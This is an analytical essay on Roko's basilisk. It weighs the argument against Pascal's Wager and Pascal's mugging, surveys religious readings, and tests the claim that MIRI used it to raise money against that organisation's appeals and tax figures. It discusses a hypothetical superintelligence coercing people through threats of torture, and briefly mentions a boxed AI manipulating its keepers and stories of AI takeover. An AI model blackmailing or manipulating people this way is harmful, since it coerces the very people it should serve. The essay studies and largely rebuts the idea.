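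Roko's plan to buy a lottery ticket and donate any winnings has the same form as Pascal's Wager. The plan might satisfy an AI that offered donors an infinite reward, but if the stakes are finite, a tiny chance of making a gift is worth only a tiny fraction of the gift.

Some retellings make the torture last forever, which weakens the argument instead of strengthening it. If there were any chance of eternal torture whatever a person did, every option would have an expected value of minus infinity, and she could not use the table to decide whether to give.

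### Many gods and many AIs

The best-known objection to the Wager is that there are many possible gods. Denis Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could use the same reasoning. J. L. Mackie pointed out that salvation might belong to the Anabaptists, the Mormons or the worshippers of Odin. James Cargile made the list infinite by imagining, for each real number, a god who prefers contemplating that number to doing anything else. The most awkward possibility for Pascal is a god who does the opposite of what Pascal promised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention Martin's "perverse master", who punishes people for betting on him and rewards people who don't.

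The same objection applies to the basilisk. Suppose there is also a 0.095% chance of an AI that punishes people who gave. The table below shows what each choice would cost:

| | AI that punishes non-givers (0.1%) | AI that punishes givers (0.095%) | Neither | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give | 1 | 10,001 | 1 | 10.5 |
| Hold back | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Giving spares the donor an expected loss of 10 from the first AI but exposes her to an expected loss of 9.5 from the second. The net gain of 0.5 is less than the gift's cost of 1, so she should keep her money. She can ignore any AI that treats everybody alike, because it adds the same expected loss to both choices.

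With these payoffs, the objection works only if the two chances are within 0.01 percentage points of each other. If the chance of an AI that punishes givers were only 0.05%, giving would save her an average of 5 at a cost of 1. The objection therefore fails if anyone can show that the first AI is appreciably more likely than the second.

Defenders of the Wager make the same kind of reply. Jeff Jordan thinks people can dismiss outlandish gods that have no tradition behind them. William Lycan and George Schlesinger argue that an absolutely perfect God is a simpler hypothesis than his rivals and therefore more probable. James Franklin notes that Pascal was writing for men in Paris in 1660 who took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Paul Saka answers that such men also knew about Judaism, Islam, several kinds of Protestantism and the pagan gods, and could easily have imagined more.

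A defender of the basilisk can argue that Roko's AI has a motive for its punishments, unlike an AI that punished people for helping to create it. That threat would only discourage people from helping, and it is hard to see why anyone would design an AI to make it.

This is a good reply to the possibility of a perverse AI, but not to that of a competing one. If two laboratories were racing to build the first superintelligence, each machine would have the same motive to punish people who had funded the other. Another AI might punish people who had given in to blackmail, to make blackmail less effective. These motives are no less plausible than the one Roko imagined, and no donor could satisfy all the AIs at once.

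Internet users have invented many rivals to the basilisk. A commenter under Rob Bensinger's *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* threatened the basilisk in return, saying that unless it went far out of its way to please him, he would build a "paperclipper", an AI whose only goal is making paperclips, "just to spite it". Another commenter suggested that an AI shut in a box might claim that only it could protect humanity from the basilisk. Others have imagined a superintelligence whose purpose is to prevent the basilisk from existing.

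The most famous rival to the basilisk is a joke by the cartoonist Randall Munroe. In the hover text of his 2014 xkcd strip about the AI-box experiment, he announced that he was working on a superintelligence that would torment "everyone who failed to make fun of the Roko's Basilisk people". The page *AI-Box Experiment* on the fan site explain xkcd points out that this is the same basilisk aimed at the opposite side. In 2025 a reader there proposed copying the basilisk and making the copy torture everyone the original spared, so that nobody would be happy.

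Nobody is likely to build Munroe's machine, but when Roko posted, the evidence for his AI was not much better, because both were just things a person had described on the internet. Roko's version may have become more likely since then because more people have heard of it, but some of those people would try to stop it. Some people have also feared the opposite threat. Ziz LaSota, for example, believed that hostile AIs would torture her for trying to save the world. Someone who gave that possibility as much weight as Roko's would have no selfish reason to donate.

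### Pascal's mugging

Rival AIs' threats are less likely to cancel out if the punishments are larger. Suppose each AI's punishment costs 10 million instead of 10,000, and the chances are still 0.1% and 0.095%. The difference of 0.005 percentage points is now worth 500 to a donor, so she should give after all.

Yudkowsky described this problem three years before Roko's post. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), he imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes. The number in the threat, 3^^^^3, is far larger still.

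The stranger is almost certainly lying. But on one influential account of probability, a claim becomes less likely as its shortest full description gets longer. Since 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols to write, the number of lives at stake can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. A person who multiplied the two would hand over the five dollars.

Yudkowsky thought that the many-gods objection easily dealt with the original Wager, because infinite prizes are all the same size and can cancel out. His possible gods included a "Professor God" who lets only atheists into Heaven. But finite threats have to cancel much more exactly. If the chance that paying will save people differs even slightly from the chance that it will kill them, that difference will outweigh everything else.

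He wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay the stranger, but he admitted that he had no satisfactory solution. He worried about an AI that would act on the calculation whatever the result, because it would lack the human instinct to laugh at the stranger.

Commenters disagreed about whether the threat's possible outcomes would cancel out. One argued that refusing to pay was as likely to save the people as to kill them. Another answered that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance, and that this difference is enough when so many lives are at stake. A third objected that anyone who named a big enough number could control a person who took such threats seriously.

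Two years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the problem into a short dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), in which Pascal meets a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger claims to have magic powers and offers Pascal extra days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal thinks the ten livres in it are worth one happy day, and he puts the chance that the mugger can and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. On average, Pascal would gain 100 happy days in return for the one he gives up. He can find no flaw in the mathematics, so he hands over his wallet.

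The basilisk is closer to Pascal's mugging than to the Wager. In both the basilisk and the mugging, the stakes are finite and somebody uses an enormous threat or promise to get something out of the victim. The main difference is that the mugger is present, and his words are at least slight evidence for what he claims. The AI does not exist yet, so its victims have to think of the threat themselves. The mugger can also ask Pascal how sceptical he is and then raise his offer. The AI cannot bargain with people in its past, although people who retell the argument sometimes raise the stakes by making the torture longer.

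Whether the basilisk counts as a mugging also depends on how likely it is. According to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, the term covers cases with both very high stakes and very small probabilities, and people sometimes misuse it for high stakes alone. Roko's estimate of one in 500 was not especially small, as people routinely insure against less likely disasters. If the chance really were that high, it would be reasonable to worry. The commenter who thought one in a billion was too high was describing something much more like a mugging, and Roko replied with the mugger's argument, that 10^50 lives were at stake.

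One possible remedy is to limit how much any outcome can matter. Another is to treat larger threats as less likely. If a punishment of 10 million were 10,000 times less likely than a punishment of 10,000, its probability would be 0.00001%. The expected loss from holding back would then fall from 10 to 1, so making the threat worse would make it less effective. This assumption is reasonable for a benevolent AI, which would want to use the mildest punishment that worked. It is harder to defend as a general policy, because someone who follows it may refuse to believe that a great many lives are at stake even when the evidence is good. Every known decision theory that reliably rules out giving in to the mugger has some other consequence that is very hard to accept.

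### The basilisk as implicit religion

Anthropologists have been more interested in why people who rejected religion came up with something so much like hell. In 2016 Beth Singler, who was working on a project about AI and robotics at the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion, prepared a conference paper on the basilisk. In *dont read this post* (Singler, 2016), she explained that she wanted to study how communities such as LessWrong draw a moral boundary between the religious and the secular, and would not debate whether the argument was valid.

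Singler published the full study in 2018 as *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* in the journal *Implicit Religion*. The journal's name refers to commitments that take a religious form, often among people who do not consider themselves religious. Her material included Roko's post, Yudkowsky's comments from 2010 and 2014, the articles on RationalWiki and in Slate, and Reddit threads from 2015 in which people tried to refute the basilisk. She also drew on science fiction and earlier writing about superintelligence.

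Singler concluded that the basilisk draws on older religious arguments, and that treating the coming superintelligence as a being with its own intentions is an example of implicit religion. She found this significant because LessWrong users were openly atheist, derided religion and contrasted it with their pursuit of rationality. The Last Word on Nothing quotes her as finding it interesting that an "explicitly secular community" was adopting religious categories and stories.

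In the 2016 survey of users of LessWrong and related sites, about 84% of those who answered a question about religion held no religious views, though only about 30% came from nonreligious families. Some users noticed the likeness to Pascal's Wager themselves, and a few said they had first heard of Roko's basilisk in Sunday school.

It is less clear that Roko's argument came from religion. Anyone who imagines a very powerful being that wants people's help may wonder what it will do to people who refuse, whether or not they have read Pascal. Bensinger complained in 2015 that people were tempted to "round off weird ideas to the nearest religious trope", and retellings have made the AI more like a god. Singler's 2016 summary, for example, calls the AI inevitable, which Roko had not claimed. Her study explains how people understood and passed on the basilisk more convincingly than it explains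 how Roko thought of it.

Fryderyk Kwiatkowski of AGH University of Krakow goes further in *Punished by the Future*, a paper for a 2026 anthropology conference. He analyses discussions in rationalist communities and threads of people reacting to the basilisk. He calls the basilisk a "vernacular theology", roughly a theology that people work out for themselves without a church. He also sees it as the dark counterpart of Silicon Valley's hopes. Optimists expect technology to free people from their bodies, but the basilisk traps them in a system that values them only for their usefulness to a machine. He attributes the horror partly to a crisis about knowledge, and not only to fear of punishment.

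That description fits people who feel trapped because they cannot forget what they have read, but not most of the people who met the argument, since about four fifths of those in the 2016 survey had never felt anxious about it. Kwiatkowski also argues that the story deprives people of agency, but the threat can only work if people can choose how to respond, and Roko himself chose to oppose the AI.

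### Estimating the chance of punishment

Roko was largely right in 2020 that the many-gods objection defeats both arguments. Someone who knows nothing about which AI will exist has no more reason to fear one that punishes her for not giving than one that punishes her for giving. But the objection depends on her ignorance. If engineers could inspect a nearly finished AI and see that it was going to punish everyone who had not helped them, the possibility of a different AI, like the one in Munroe's joke, would not be a reason to dismiss the threat.

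Pascal's table also requires someone to supply the probability, which depends heavily on decision theory. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 1% chance of an AI that might gain from such a threat and could find her, and a 10% chance that this AI would really punish her. Multiplying these gives her figure of 0.1%. If the objection that the AI would do better to bluff then leads her to lower the 10% to 0.1%, the overall chance falls to 0.001%, and her expected loss from not donating falls to 0.1. She should then keep her money even if there are no rival AIs.

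LessWrong's page on *Roko's basilisk* similarly argues that for an AI to carry out threats against people who refuse to give in to blackmail, it and its victims would need a great deal of shared information and trust. According to the page, there is no sign of either.

If the threat did work as Roko feared, it might not resemble Pascal's Wager at all. In LessWrong's example, Alice knows for certain what Bob will do, so she has no tiny probabilities to multiply and no rival threats to consider. She has to decide whether to be someone who gives in to threats, which Pascal's argument does not address.

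## Where the fundraising charge came from and how it is answered

An unsound argument can still raise money, so the basilisk's flaws do not settle whether anyone used it to do so. Critics of LessWrong and the Singularity Institute have alleged that people there believed the argument and that somebody used it to get donations. The first accusation is older and much more common, but the second is more serious, and people who retell the story do not always distinguish them.

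### How the wording changed

An anonymous editor first added the story to RationalWiki a few months after Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post. In the passage, which LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* preserves, the editor accused LessWrong's users only of believing in the idea. The editor wrote that just knowing about it supposedly made it more likely to come true, and that Yudkowsky and his fellow rationalists were keeping everyone safe by deleting it. The editor did not mention donors, the Institute or an AI.

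In June 2014, in *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm*, a MetaFilter user posted an extract from RationalWiki's later article. The extract was about distress and belief and did not mention donations. David Auerbach's article in Slate a month later was also about belief. He warned that messianic ambitions and "a lot of cash" were a bad combination, but he was describing what people with such ambitions might do with money, not how they had got it.

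The charge about donations appears in a version of RationalWiki's article that Rob Bensinger quoted in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* in October 2015. RationalWiki's editors described the basilisk as "an argument used to try and suggest" that people should accept certain ideas about the singularity, "or even donate money to them", but did not name anyone who had used it this way.

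By March 2021, RationalWiki's editors had softened the sentence in *Roko's basilisk* to say that the basilisk "suggests people should weigh possible punishment versus reward" and so accept these ideas or support them financially. This replaced a claim about what people did, which needs an example to support it, with a claim about what follows from the argument, which anyone can judge by reading it. The editors knew of Bensinger's complaint, because they cite his post as a source for the end of LessWrong's ban, but they may have had other reasons for the change.

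In 2021, RationalWiki's *LessWrong* still made a stronger claim, that some readers "had nightmares about being tortured for not donating enough to SIAI", using the Institute's initials. Roko had reported nightmares in one person, who worked at the Institute, and he had written about donations to reduce existential risk in general. Yudkowsky's deletion notice gives some support to the claim that more than one person had nightmares. But nothing Roko or Yudkowsky wrote at the time supports the detail about the Institute, which changes a vague fear into a fear of not donating to a particular charity.

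Most later writers left money out. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*, from May 2018, describes a choice between helping to create the basilisk and stalling it. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, a critical blog post from 2020, calls it basically a meme for mocking LessWrong and expresses uncertainty about how seriously anyone had taken it. A March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk* describes the AI as punishing people who failed to work tirelessly to create it, without mentioning donors.

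Critics were still making the accusation of belief in July 2026. West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) quotes Carl Brown, of Internet of Bugs, who called the basilisk "even more unhinged than it sounds". Brown conceded that some people worried about AI reject every version of it, but he thought it still showed how much power rationalists expect a superintelligence to have. He also thought the story colours people's ideas about AI even when they are told not to take it seriously. The blog's writer called the frightened people "True Believers" in something magical. Neither accused anyone of asking for money.

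David Gerard, a journalist who writes about cryptocurrency, comes closer to doing so. In 2018 he listed the basilisk among his works in progress, and in June 2023 he used it as a tag on a post about cryptocurrency promoters moving into AI. The post's tagline is "The same grift by the same grifters". That is an accusation about money, but promoters can sell AI on hopes of profit without using the basilisk's threat of torture.

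### What the accusers can point to

The accusers have a better case than the lack of a named example suggests, because Roko's post itself was explicitly about donors. It described a punishment for people who gave less than they could.

RationalWiki's editors also argue that LessWrong had prepared its users to believe such a threat. They accept that neither the forum nor Yudkowsky advocated the basilisk, but write that "they do advocate almost all of the premises that add up to it". In support, they link to essays in which Yudkowsky argued that a perfect copy of a person is that person, that many-worlds quantum mechanics is correct and that people should do the arithmetic on suffering even when the answer repels them. According to the editors, the people who became severely distressed had immersed themselves in ideas like these.

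But "almost all" leaves out the important premises. Yudkowsky denied that a benevolent AI would torture people for not helping it, and he thought people should refuse to give in to blackmail. His essays may have made some readers easier to frighten, but he did not hold the beliefs that would have made paying sensible.

The forum also had close ties to the charity. Anyone could post on LessWrong without the Institute's approval, but according to RationalWiki's *LessWrong*, the Institute hosted and maintained the site and found recruits and donations there. The article quotes the Institute's 2009 tax return, which describes the site as useful for "careful thinking about optimal philanthropy". So when Roko wrote about what donors owed, he was writing for people the Institute hoped would donate.

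The most damaging version of the case combines Roko's threat with something the Institute had already told a supporter. Roko did not name a charity, so a donor could have satisfied his AI by paying for research on pandemics or asteroids. But RationalWiki's editors cite an April 2010 comment by a programmer who was giving the Institute as much as possible. The programmer had asked the Institute about splitting the donations with another group, and wrote that "of course they said" giving it everything would do the most to reduce existential risk. Somebody who believed both Roko and the Institute would conclude that she had to give the Institute everything or risk torture.

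She would have had to connect the programmer's comment to Roko's post herself, however. The comment predates the post by three months and contains no threat. Most charities think their own work is a good use of a donor's money and will probably say so if a donor asks.

The editors add that people inside the Institute were already discussing something like the basilisk by July 2010. If so, its staff knew that the argument could frighten people, since it had frightened one of their colleagues. This gave them an opportunity to exploit the argument but also a reason to keep quiet about it, and Yudkowsky reacted by trying to suppress it.

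Finally, the editors report that in April 2014 the Institute, by then called MIRI, asked LessWrong users to think up frightening stories of AI takeover "for marketing purposes". That suggests a willingness to use fear, but a different kind of fear. The post they cite, by Katja Grace, asked for ways an AI might seize power. Such an AI would presumably harm donors along with everyone else, so these stories give nobody a reason to think a donation would buy personal safety.

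RationalWiki's editors dislike the Institute and had searched its record for embarrassing material. Their section on its finances covers its rich backers, Yudkowsky's salary, a theft of $118,000 and its regular requests for money. They say those requests rested on the claim that the Institute was uniquely working to save the world. They do not mention the basilisk there.

### Bensinger's reply

Bensinger answered that Roko was arguing against building the AI, that other LessWrong users had rejected his argument, and that nobody had ever cited an example of someone using it to get donations. He thought this mattered because trying to extort money with a bad argument is a much more serious charge than the one he considered accurate, that "Bob owns a blog where someone once posted a bad philosophy argument".

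Bensinger's main evidence about Roko is an exchange about pitchforks in the comments on the original post. A commenter named Gerard predicted a mob at the Institute's gates instead of more donations, and Roko sided with the mob. (Bensinger gives only the surname, so it is unclear whether this was the journalist David Gerard.) In the same reply, Roko proposed replacing coherent extrapolated volition with a goal that would rule out such threats.

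RationalWiki's editors, who had a cached copy of the thread and no wish to help the Institute, quote the same proposal in almost the same words. They leave out the sentence about pitchforks, so that sentence rests on Bensinger's quotation. Without it, Roko's proposal could be a loyal supporter's suggestion for improving the plan, but the sentence puts him on the side of a mob at the gates and makes clear that he objects to the plan.

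Bensinger still slightly overstates the case when he says that Roko was doing the opposite of seeking donations for Friendly AI research. Roko objected to one goal for the AI and wanted the Institute to choose another, which is compatible with wanting it to have more money. Roko's lottery scheme, which Bensinger does not mention, was also a way to escape punishment by promising money to AI research, though hardly anyone who followed it would have had winnings to give.

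Gerard's prediction about the effect on donors has some support. In September 2010, after reading about Roko's post and Yudkowsky's response, a user called waitingforgodel wrote that the Institute's people had gone from nerdy and fun to "scary-cult-like-weirdos", and was no longer sure about continuing to help the Institute. The user, who later threatened to make a catastrophe more likely in protest at the ban, was reacting more to the censorship than to the threat in Roko's post. But the statement is evidence from the time that a supporter had become less inclined to help.

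Other users' rejection of the argument is weaker evidence against the charge than it seems. It makes it unlikely that many of them sincerely urged their friends to pay, but someone could use the argument to raise money without believing it. The ban is better evidence, because an organisation that wanted to raise money with a threat would need potential donors to hear about it, and Yudkowsky spent five years trying to prevent that. Banning an idea can attract attention to it, but a fundraiser who relied on that would still have to tell people where to send the money.

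Bensinger's strongest point is about the missing examples. People who say the basilisk was used to raise money should be able to describe at least one occasion, and RationalWiki's editors described none, even though they had collected deleted comments, old tax returns and screenshots. This does not prove that it never happened, since someone could have used the basilisk to ask for money in a private conversation.

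### How other writers picked it up

Bensinger suspected "citogenesis", a process in which a reference site publishes an unsupported statement, journalists repeat it and their articles then seem to confirm it. He gave two examples. Outer Places reported that Roko wanted everyone to work to appease an all-powerful AI, and Business Insider told readers to help the robots or be killed by them.

Both articles wrongly present Roko as an advocate for the AI, but neither mentions donations in the passages Bensinger quotes. His examples show that journalists repeated the mistake about Roko's conclusion, but not that the fundraising charge spread in the same way. The later articles and blogs that leave out money suggest that the charge did not spread very far.

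RationalWiki had the influence to spread the charge. In the November 2014 LessWrong thread *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a user reported that a Google search for LessWrong and the basilisk put RationalWiki's article at the top, with nothing from Yudkowsky or other LessWrong users on the first page. The scholar Beth Singler also lists RationalWiki's article on LessWrong in the references of *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*, along with LessWrong's own page.

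Users in the same thread disagreed about who was to blame. One said that Yudkowsky had no right to complain about people learning the story from RationalWiki when he had forbidden them to discuss it on LessWrong. Another replied that a person can help cause a wrong and still have the right to object to it. Both were right, because Yudkowsky's ban left RationalWiki's editors without competition, but the editors were still responsible for what they wrote.

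### Yudkowsky's answer on Reddit

Yudkowsky himself answered on Reddit in 2014, apparently during the argument over the xkcd strip, since a LessWrong user discussing the strip remembered having just read his answer there. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* quotes the central passage. He put the probability of a Friendly AI torturing people who had not helped it at about zero, and wrote that if he had ever expected a particular design to do this, "I would just build a different AI instead". He asked what kind of monster or idiot people took him for. He added that, under the decision theories he had worked on, rational agents ignore blackmail.

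Yudkowsky is answering the accusation that he believed in the basilisk. Neither this passage nor the longer 2014 explanations that LessWrong reproduces includes a denial that the Institute used the threat to raise money. He may not have thought that anyone was seriously accusing him of that. But what he did say would have ruined such an appeal, because someone who thinks the AI will not torture anyone, and that she should refuse to pay even if it threatens her with torture, has no reason to donate out of fear.

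Critics can object that Yudkowsky wrote this four years later, when the basilisk had become an embarrassment. But he had already given part of this answer in July 2010, when he told readers in an angry, alarmed comment to "ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail", and so not to pay.

### What follows from "if"

Roko's central claim was that if people build this AI, it will punish those who gave too little. Bensinger pointed out that someone who accepts this claim may conclude either that she should give or that nobody should build the AI. People who draw these different conclusions agree about what the AI would do but disagree about whether anyone can prevent it, or about whose suffering counts.

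To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 0.1% chance that people will build the AI, and that it would punish 1,000 other people, each of whom would suffer a loss of 10,000. A woman can spend 1 on helping to build it, which makes her safe, or spend 1 on trying to prevent it. Either way, she changes the chance that it will exist by one in a million. This changes the other 1,000 people's combined expected loss by 1,000 × 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 10.

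| | Her own expected cost | Change in other people's expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay to help build it | 1 | +10 | 11 |
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Pay to prevent it | about 11 | −10 | about 1 |

Someone who cares only about herself should pay to help build the AI, while someone who cares equally about everyone should pay to prevent it, even though this leaves her in slightly more danger of ruin than if she had helped build it. Most of Roko's readers already gave money to help strangers, so his conclusion was the natural one for them.

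The result changes if the AI is inevitable. Her money then has no effect on the other victims, and trying to prevent the AI only leaves her worse off, so she does best to give in. RationalWiki's editors called the AI "inevitable" in their summary of the argument, and many retellings do the same. Anyone who reads that version will find it hard to see why Roko would have told the story except to make people help.

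The table leaves out the good that a benevolent AI would do, which might easily outweigh the suffering of 1,000 people. That would be a reason to build a benevolent AI, but not to make it punish people. Roko and Yudkowsky agreed at least that if a design would lead to torture, the designers should change it.

Somebody else could still use Roko's claim to ask for money. Roko's intentions are good evidence about Roko, but they don't show what the Institute or its supporters did with his argument.

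### Four different claims

People who say that the basilisk "was used" to raise money could mean any of these:

1. The Institute threatened people with the AI's punishment when it asked for donations.
2. Its supporters did so on their own initiative.
3. Frightened people gave money without anybody asking them to.
4. The Institute's appeals relied on similarly enormous stakes but did not include the threat.

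To show that the Institute itself used the threat, an accuser would need an appeal from its staff that linked not donating to later punishment by an AI. A dated letter, web page or recording would be the best evidence. A recipient's account of a private conversation would also count, especially if a second person had heard the same thing. Showing that the Institute ran the forum where Roko posted, or that its staff had discussed the idea among themselves, would not be enough.

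The charge would hold against MIRI's supporters only if one of them had seriously used the basilisk to ask for money. Michael Anissimov's 2013 remark about taking the basilisk seriously does not meet this condition, because he was not asking for a donation. In the 2014 xkcd thread, one user proposed giving a basilisk to anyone who did not donate, but this was one of several jokes about plush basilisks. Others in the thread wanted to use the publicity to interest people in MIRI, but they planned to steer visitors away from the basilisk and towards MIRI's mathematics problems. Even a sincere threat from a supporter would implicate MIRI only if its staff had encouraged it or knowingly let it continue.

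If frightened people gave without being asked, there would be no appeal to find. The evidence would have to come from donors who said that fear of the AI had made them give, preferably with records showing that they gave more after hearing the argument. The comparison with earlier giving matters because the programmer who was already donating as much as possible in April 2010 could have read Roko's post in July, been terrified and gone on giving the same amount. The basilisk question in the 2016 survey of users of LessWrong and related sites covered only anxiety, so the answers do not show whether fear led anyone to give.

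Fear might also have led people to do something other than donate. A MetaFilter commenter found it odd that frightened users were trying to hide from the AI instead of warning the public. Roko himself comes closest to a known case of someone spending money because of the argument. He said he was carrying out his lottery plan, but unless he won, the money went to the lottery.

The claim about enormous stakes is the easiest to test, since it requires only the text of the Institute's appeals, and it is also the least damaging. A charity that warns of human extinction describes a harm that it hopes to prevent and that would fall on donors and non-donors alike. People can reasonably complain that the warning is exaggerated or rests on tiny probabilities. But it gives a selfish person hardly any reason to donate, because she benefits just as much if other people pay. Roko had complained about this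 problem the day before he posted the basilisk, which would have solved it by making the punishment personal. An appeal to save the world, however extravagant, is therefore not a milder form of the basilisk's threat, and finding one would not make it more likely that the Institute had also threatened its donors.

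## What the Singularity Institute's fundraising record shows

The Institute asked for money in public, so anyone can check whether it threatened people with the basilisk in its written appeals. Several appeals from before and after Roko's post are still on MIRI's website, along with notices of what they raised. The name Machine Intelligence Research Institute appears in the ones from 2009 to 2011, although the charity did not take that name until 2013, so someone has edited at least the name.

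### The appeals

The Institute's last big appeal before Roko's post began in December 2009. In *Announcing the 2010 Singularity Research Challenge* (2009), the Institute promised "unusually good philanthropic returns", meaning better odds of a positive singularity and lower odds of human extinction. Five supporters had offered $100,000 to match other donations until the end of February, and donors could choose which of the Institute's proposed projects to fund.

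In *2010 Singularity Research Challenge Fulfilled!* (2010), the Institute announced that it had reached its fundraising goal and wrote that every donation helped towards "maximizing the probability of a positive Singularity". Less than five months later, Roko wrote that frightened donors would "increase the chances of a positive singularity". He was an intern at the Institute, so the similar wording is not surprising, but it may help explain why some readers took his argument for the Institute's own.

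The next appeal came in December 2010, five months after Roko's post. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans, who ran a software company, offered to match donations up to $125,000. MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010) begins by asking whether the reader wants to do the most expected good per dollar, then argues that machines more intelligent than people could design still better machines and transform the world "for better or for worse". Tallinn adds that humanity has only one chance to get this right.

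A third appeal followed in July 2011, almost exactly a year after Roko's post. MIRI's *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) lists the publication of Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory among the Institute's recent achievements. The Institute was therefore advertising the kind of decision theory Roko had relied on, but only as research. The appeal also quotes Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder, who had given to the Institute and called it "a very leveraged kind of philanthropy" because a small amount of money could make a big difference.

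In the summer of 2015 the Institute, by then renamed MIRI, asked for more donations. Soares (2015), then its executive director, wrote that AI could greatly accelerate human progress or cut it short, and that MIRI wanted to do technical work to help people get the benefits safely. The appeal raised $631,957 from 263 donors.

After 2019, MIRI did not run another fundraiser until December 2025. It had spent about two decades trying to work out how to build a superintelligence safely, but by then it wanted governments to stop anyone from building one. Its appeal (MIRI, 2025) quotes a book in which Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

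| Appeal | Sought from donors | Raised from donors | Matching money |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2009 to February 2010 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| December 2010 to January 2011 | $125,000 | $125,000 | $125,000 |
| July to August 2011 | $125,000 | $125,000 | $125,000 |
| December 2025 | $4,400,000 | $1,802,437 | $1,600,000 |

The results for the two middle appeals come from MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* (2011) and *2011 Summer Matching Challenge Success!* (2011). The 2025 figures come from MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

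None of the four appeals in the table mentions an AI punishing people for not giving. The 2025 appeal is easily the most frightening, but it warns that donors would die along with everyone else, and it asks for money to stop the AI. In the popular version of the basilisk, where the AI punishes anyone who did not help to build it, people who gave to MIRI in 2025 would be among the most likely to be punished. In Roko's own version, the AI might have treated them better, because it wanted people to spend their money on reducing existential risk.

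### Contributions around 2010

American charities report their income each year on a tax return called Form 990. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* gives these figures:

| Year | Contributions | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,002 | $914,898 |
| 2011 | $664,211 | $946,356 |
| 2012 | $1,006,055 | $1,633,946 |
| 2013 | $1,329,419 | $1,722,383 |
| 2014 | $1,237,556 | $1,127,845 |
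| 2015 | $1,584,114 | $1,659,357 |

Contributions are a better measure of donors' giving than total revenue, which also includes income from the Institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and gains or losses from selling assets. Asset sales brought in more than $300,000 in both 2012 and 2013 and lost money in 2014.

Contributions to the Institute rose by 75% in 2010, the year of Roko's post, from $432,139 in 2009, then fell by 12% in 2011. A critic could cite the increase as evidence that the basilisk was used to raise money, though a defender could reply that contributions fell after the post's readers had had more time to worry about it.

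Both comparisons are weak evidence of the post's effect on donations. The returns cover calendar years, and Roko posted in late July, so the 2010 figure includes nearly seven months before the post and five months after it. The appeal that ended in February 2010 raised $200,000, including the matching money. If all of that arrived in 2010, it accounts for about 60% of the rise, and none of it could have been a response to his post.

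A few rich people could also have caused the whole change. *SIAI* (2011), a LessWrong user's review of the Institute's tax returns up to 2009, found that a handful of large donors supplied most of its income. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. Those three gifts total $323,000, almost exactly the amount by which contributions rose in 2010. Contributions fell by about $92,000 in 2011, less than Thiel's 2007 gift alone.

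Donations from a few terrified forum users would hardly show up in the year's total. If ten of them had each given $1,000 after reading Roko's post, they would have supplied 1.3% of that year's contributions.

Later contributions did not follow the basilisk's fame either. They fell by 7% in 2014, when Slate and xkcd introduced the argument to a much larger audience, and rose by 28% in 2015. They reached $25.8 million in 2021 and were down to $595,907 in 2024. Cryptocurrency probably explains much of the 2021 peak, since MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists an anonymous Ethereum investor, who gave in 2018 and 2021, among its largest donors. Large gifts still dominate. About 350 people gave to the 2025 appeal, and soon afterwards MIRI received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, together about seven times what those 350 people gave.

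The published returns do not show when each donor gave or who had read Roko's post, so nobody can use them to check whether giving rose more among readers than among other people after 23 July 2010.

### What donors said

Some donors have explained why they gave. Tallinn and Thiel did so in the appeals, and in January 2011 the Institute was preparing a web page where others could do the same. *SIAI* gives the most detailed explanation. Its writer had never given to the Institute but had pledged enough to send one person to its rationality camp.

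The reviewer was worried about existential risk and wrote, "I feel that I should do more". Roko had this sort of conscientious reader in mind, including the possible conflict at home, since the reviewer still had to settle on a sum that would not annoy their wife. But the reviewer's reasons for donating were mostly about management. They thought that the Institute had spent its money carefully, that the conference paid for itself, and that the staff were getting more done at lower cost. The review does not mention punishment by an AI, although LessWrong's moderators would probably have removed such a remark in 2011.

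No comparable account has turned up from anyone who gave to the Institute because they feared the basilisk, or who felt that someone had used it to press them for money. RationalWiki's editors would have been glad to publish one, and frightened readers were already writing to them for help. In the 2014 LessWrong discussion of the xkcd strip, Alexander Kruel, a persistent critic of the Institute who posted as XiXiDu, advised people who wanted to understand the affair to read all of Yudkowsky's comments on it in chronological order, which would tell them a good deal about Yudkowsky but would not provide testimony from donors.

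In the same discussion, *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a user called Omid asked whether refusing to give in because Yudkowsky said so would be enough protection, and what to do if it wasn't. Another user could easily have suggested a donation, but replied that Omid was already safe because the basilisk did not exist.

MIRI did come up elsewhere in the thread as a possible recipient of money, in a joke about selling plush basilisks. The user who suggested it wanted LessWrong to "reclaim" the basilisk as an involuntary mascot, so that when outsiders said LessWrong was terrified of it, users could agree and ask, "Would you like to buy a plush one?" Others said the mascot should be a paperclip, proposed recolouring a toy Cthulhu to save money, or offered to sell empty boxes labelled "Don't look!" There is no sign that MIRI ever made the toys.

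### How much the silence proves

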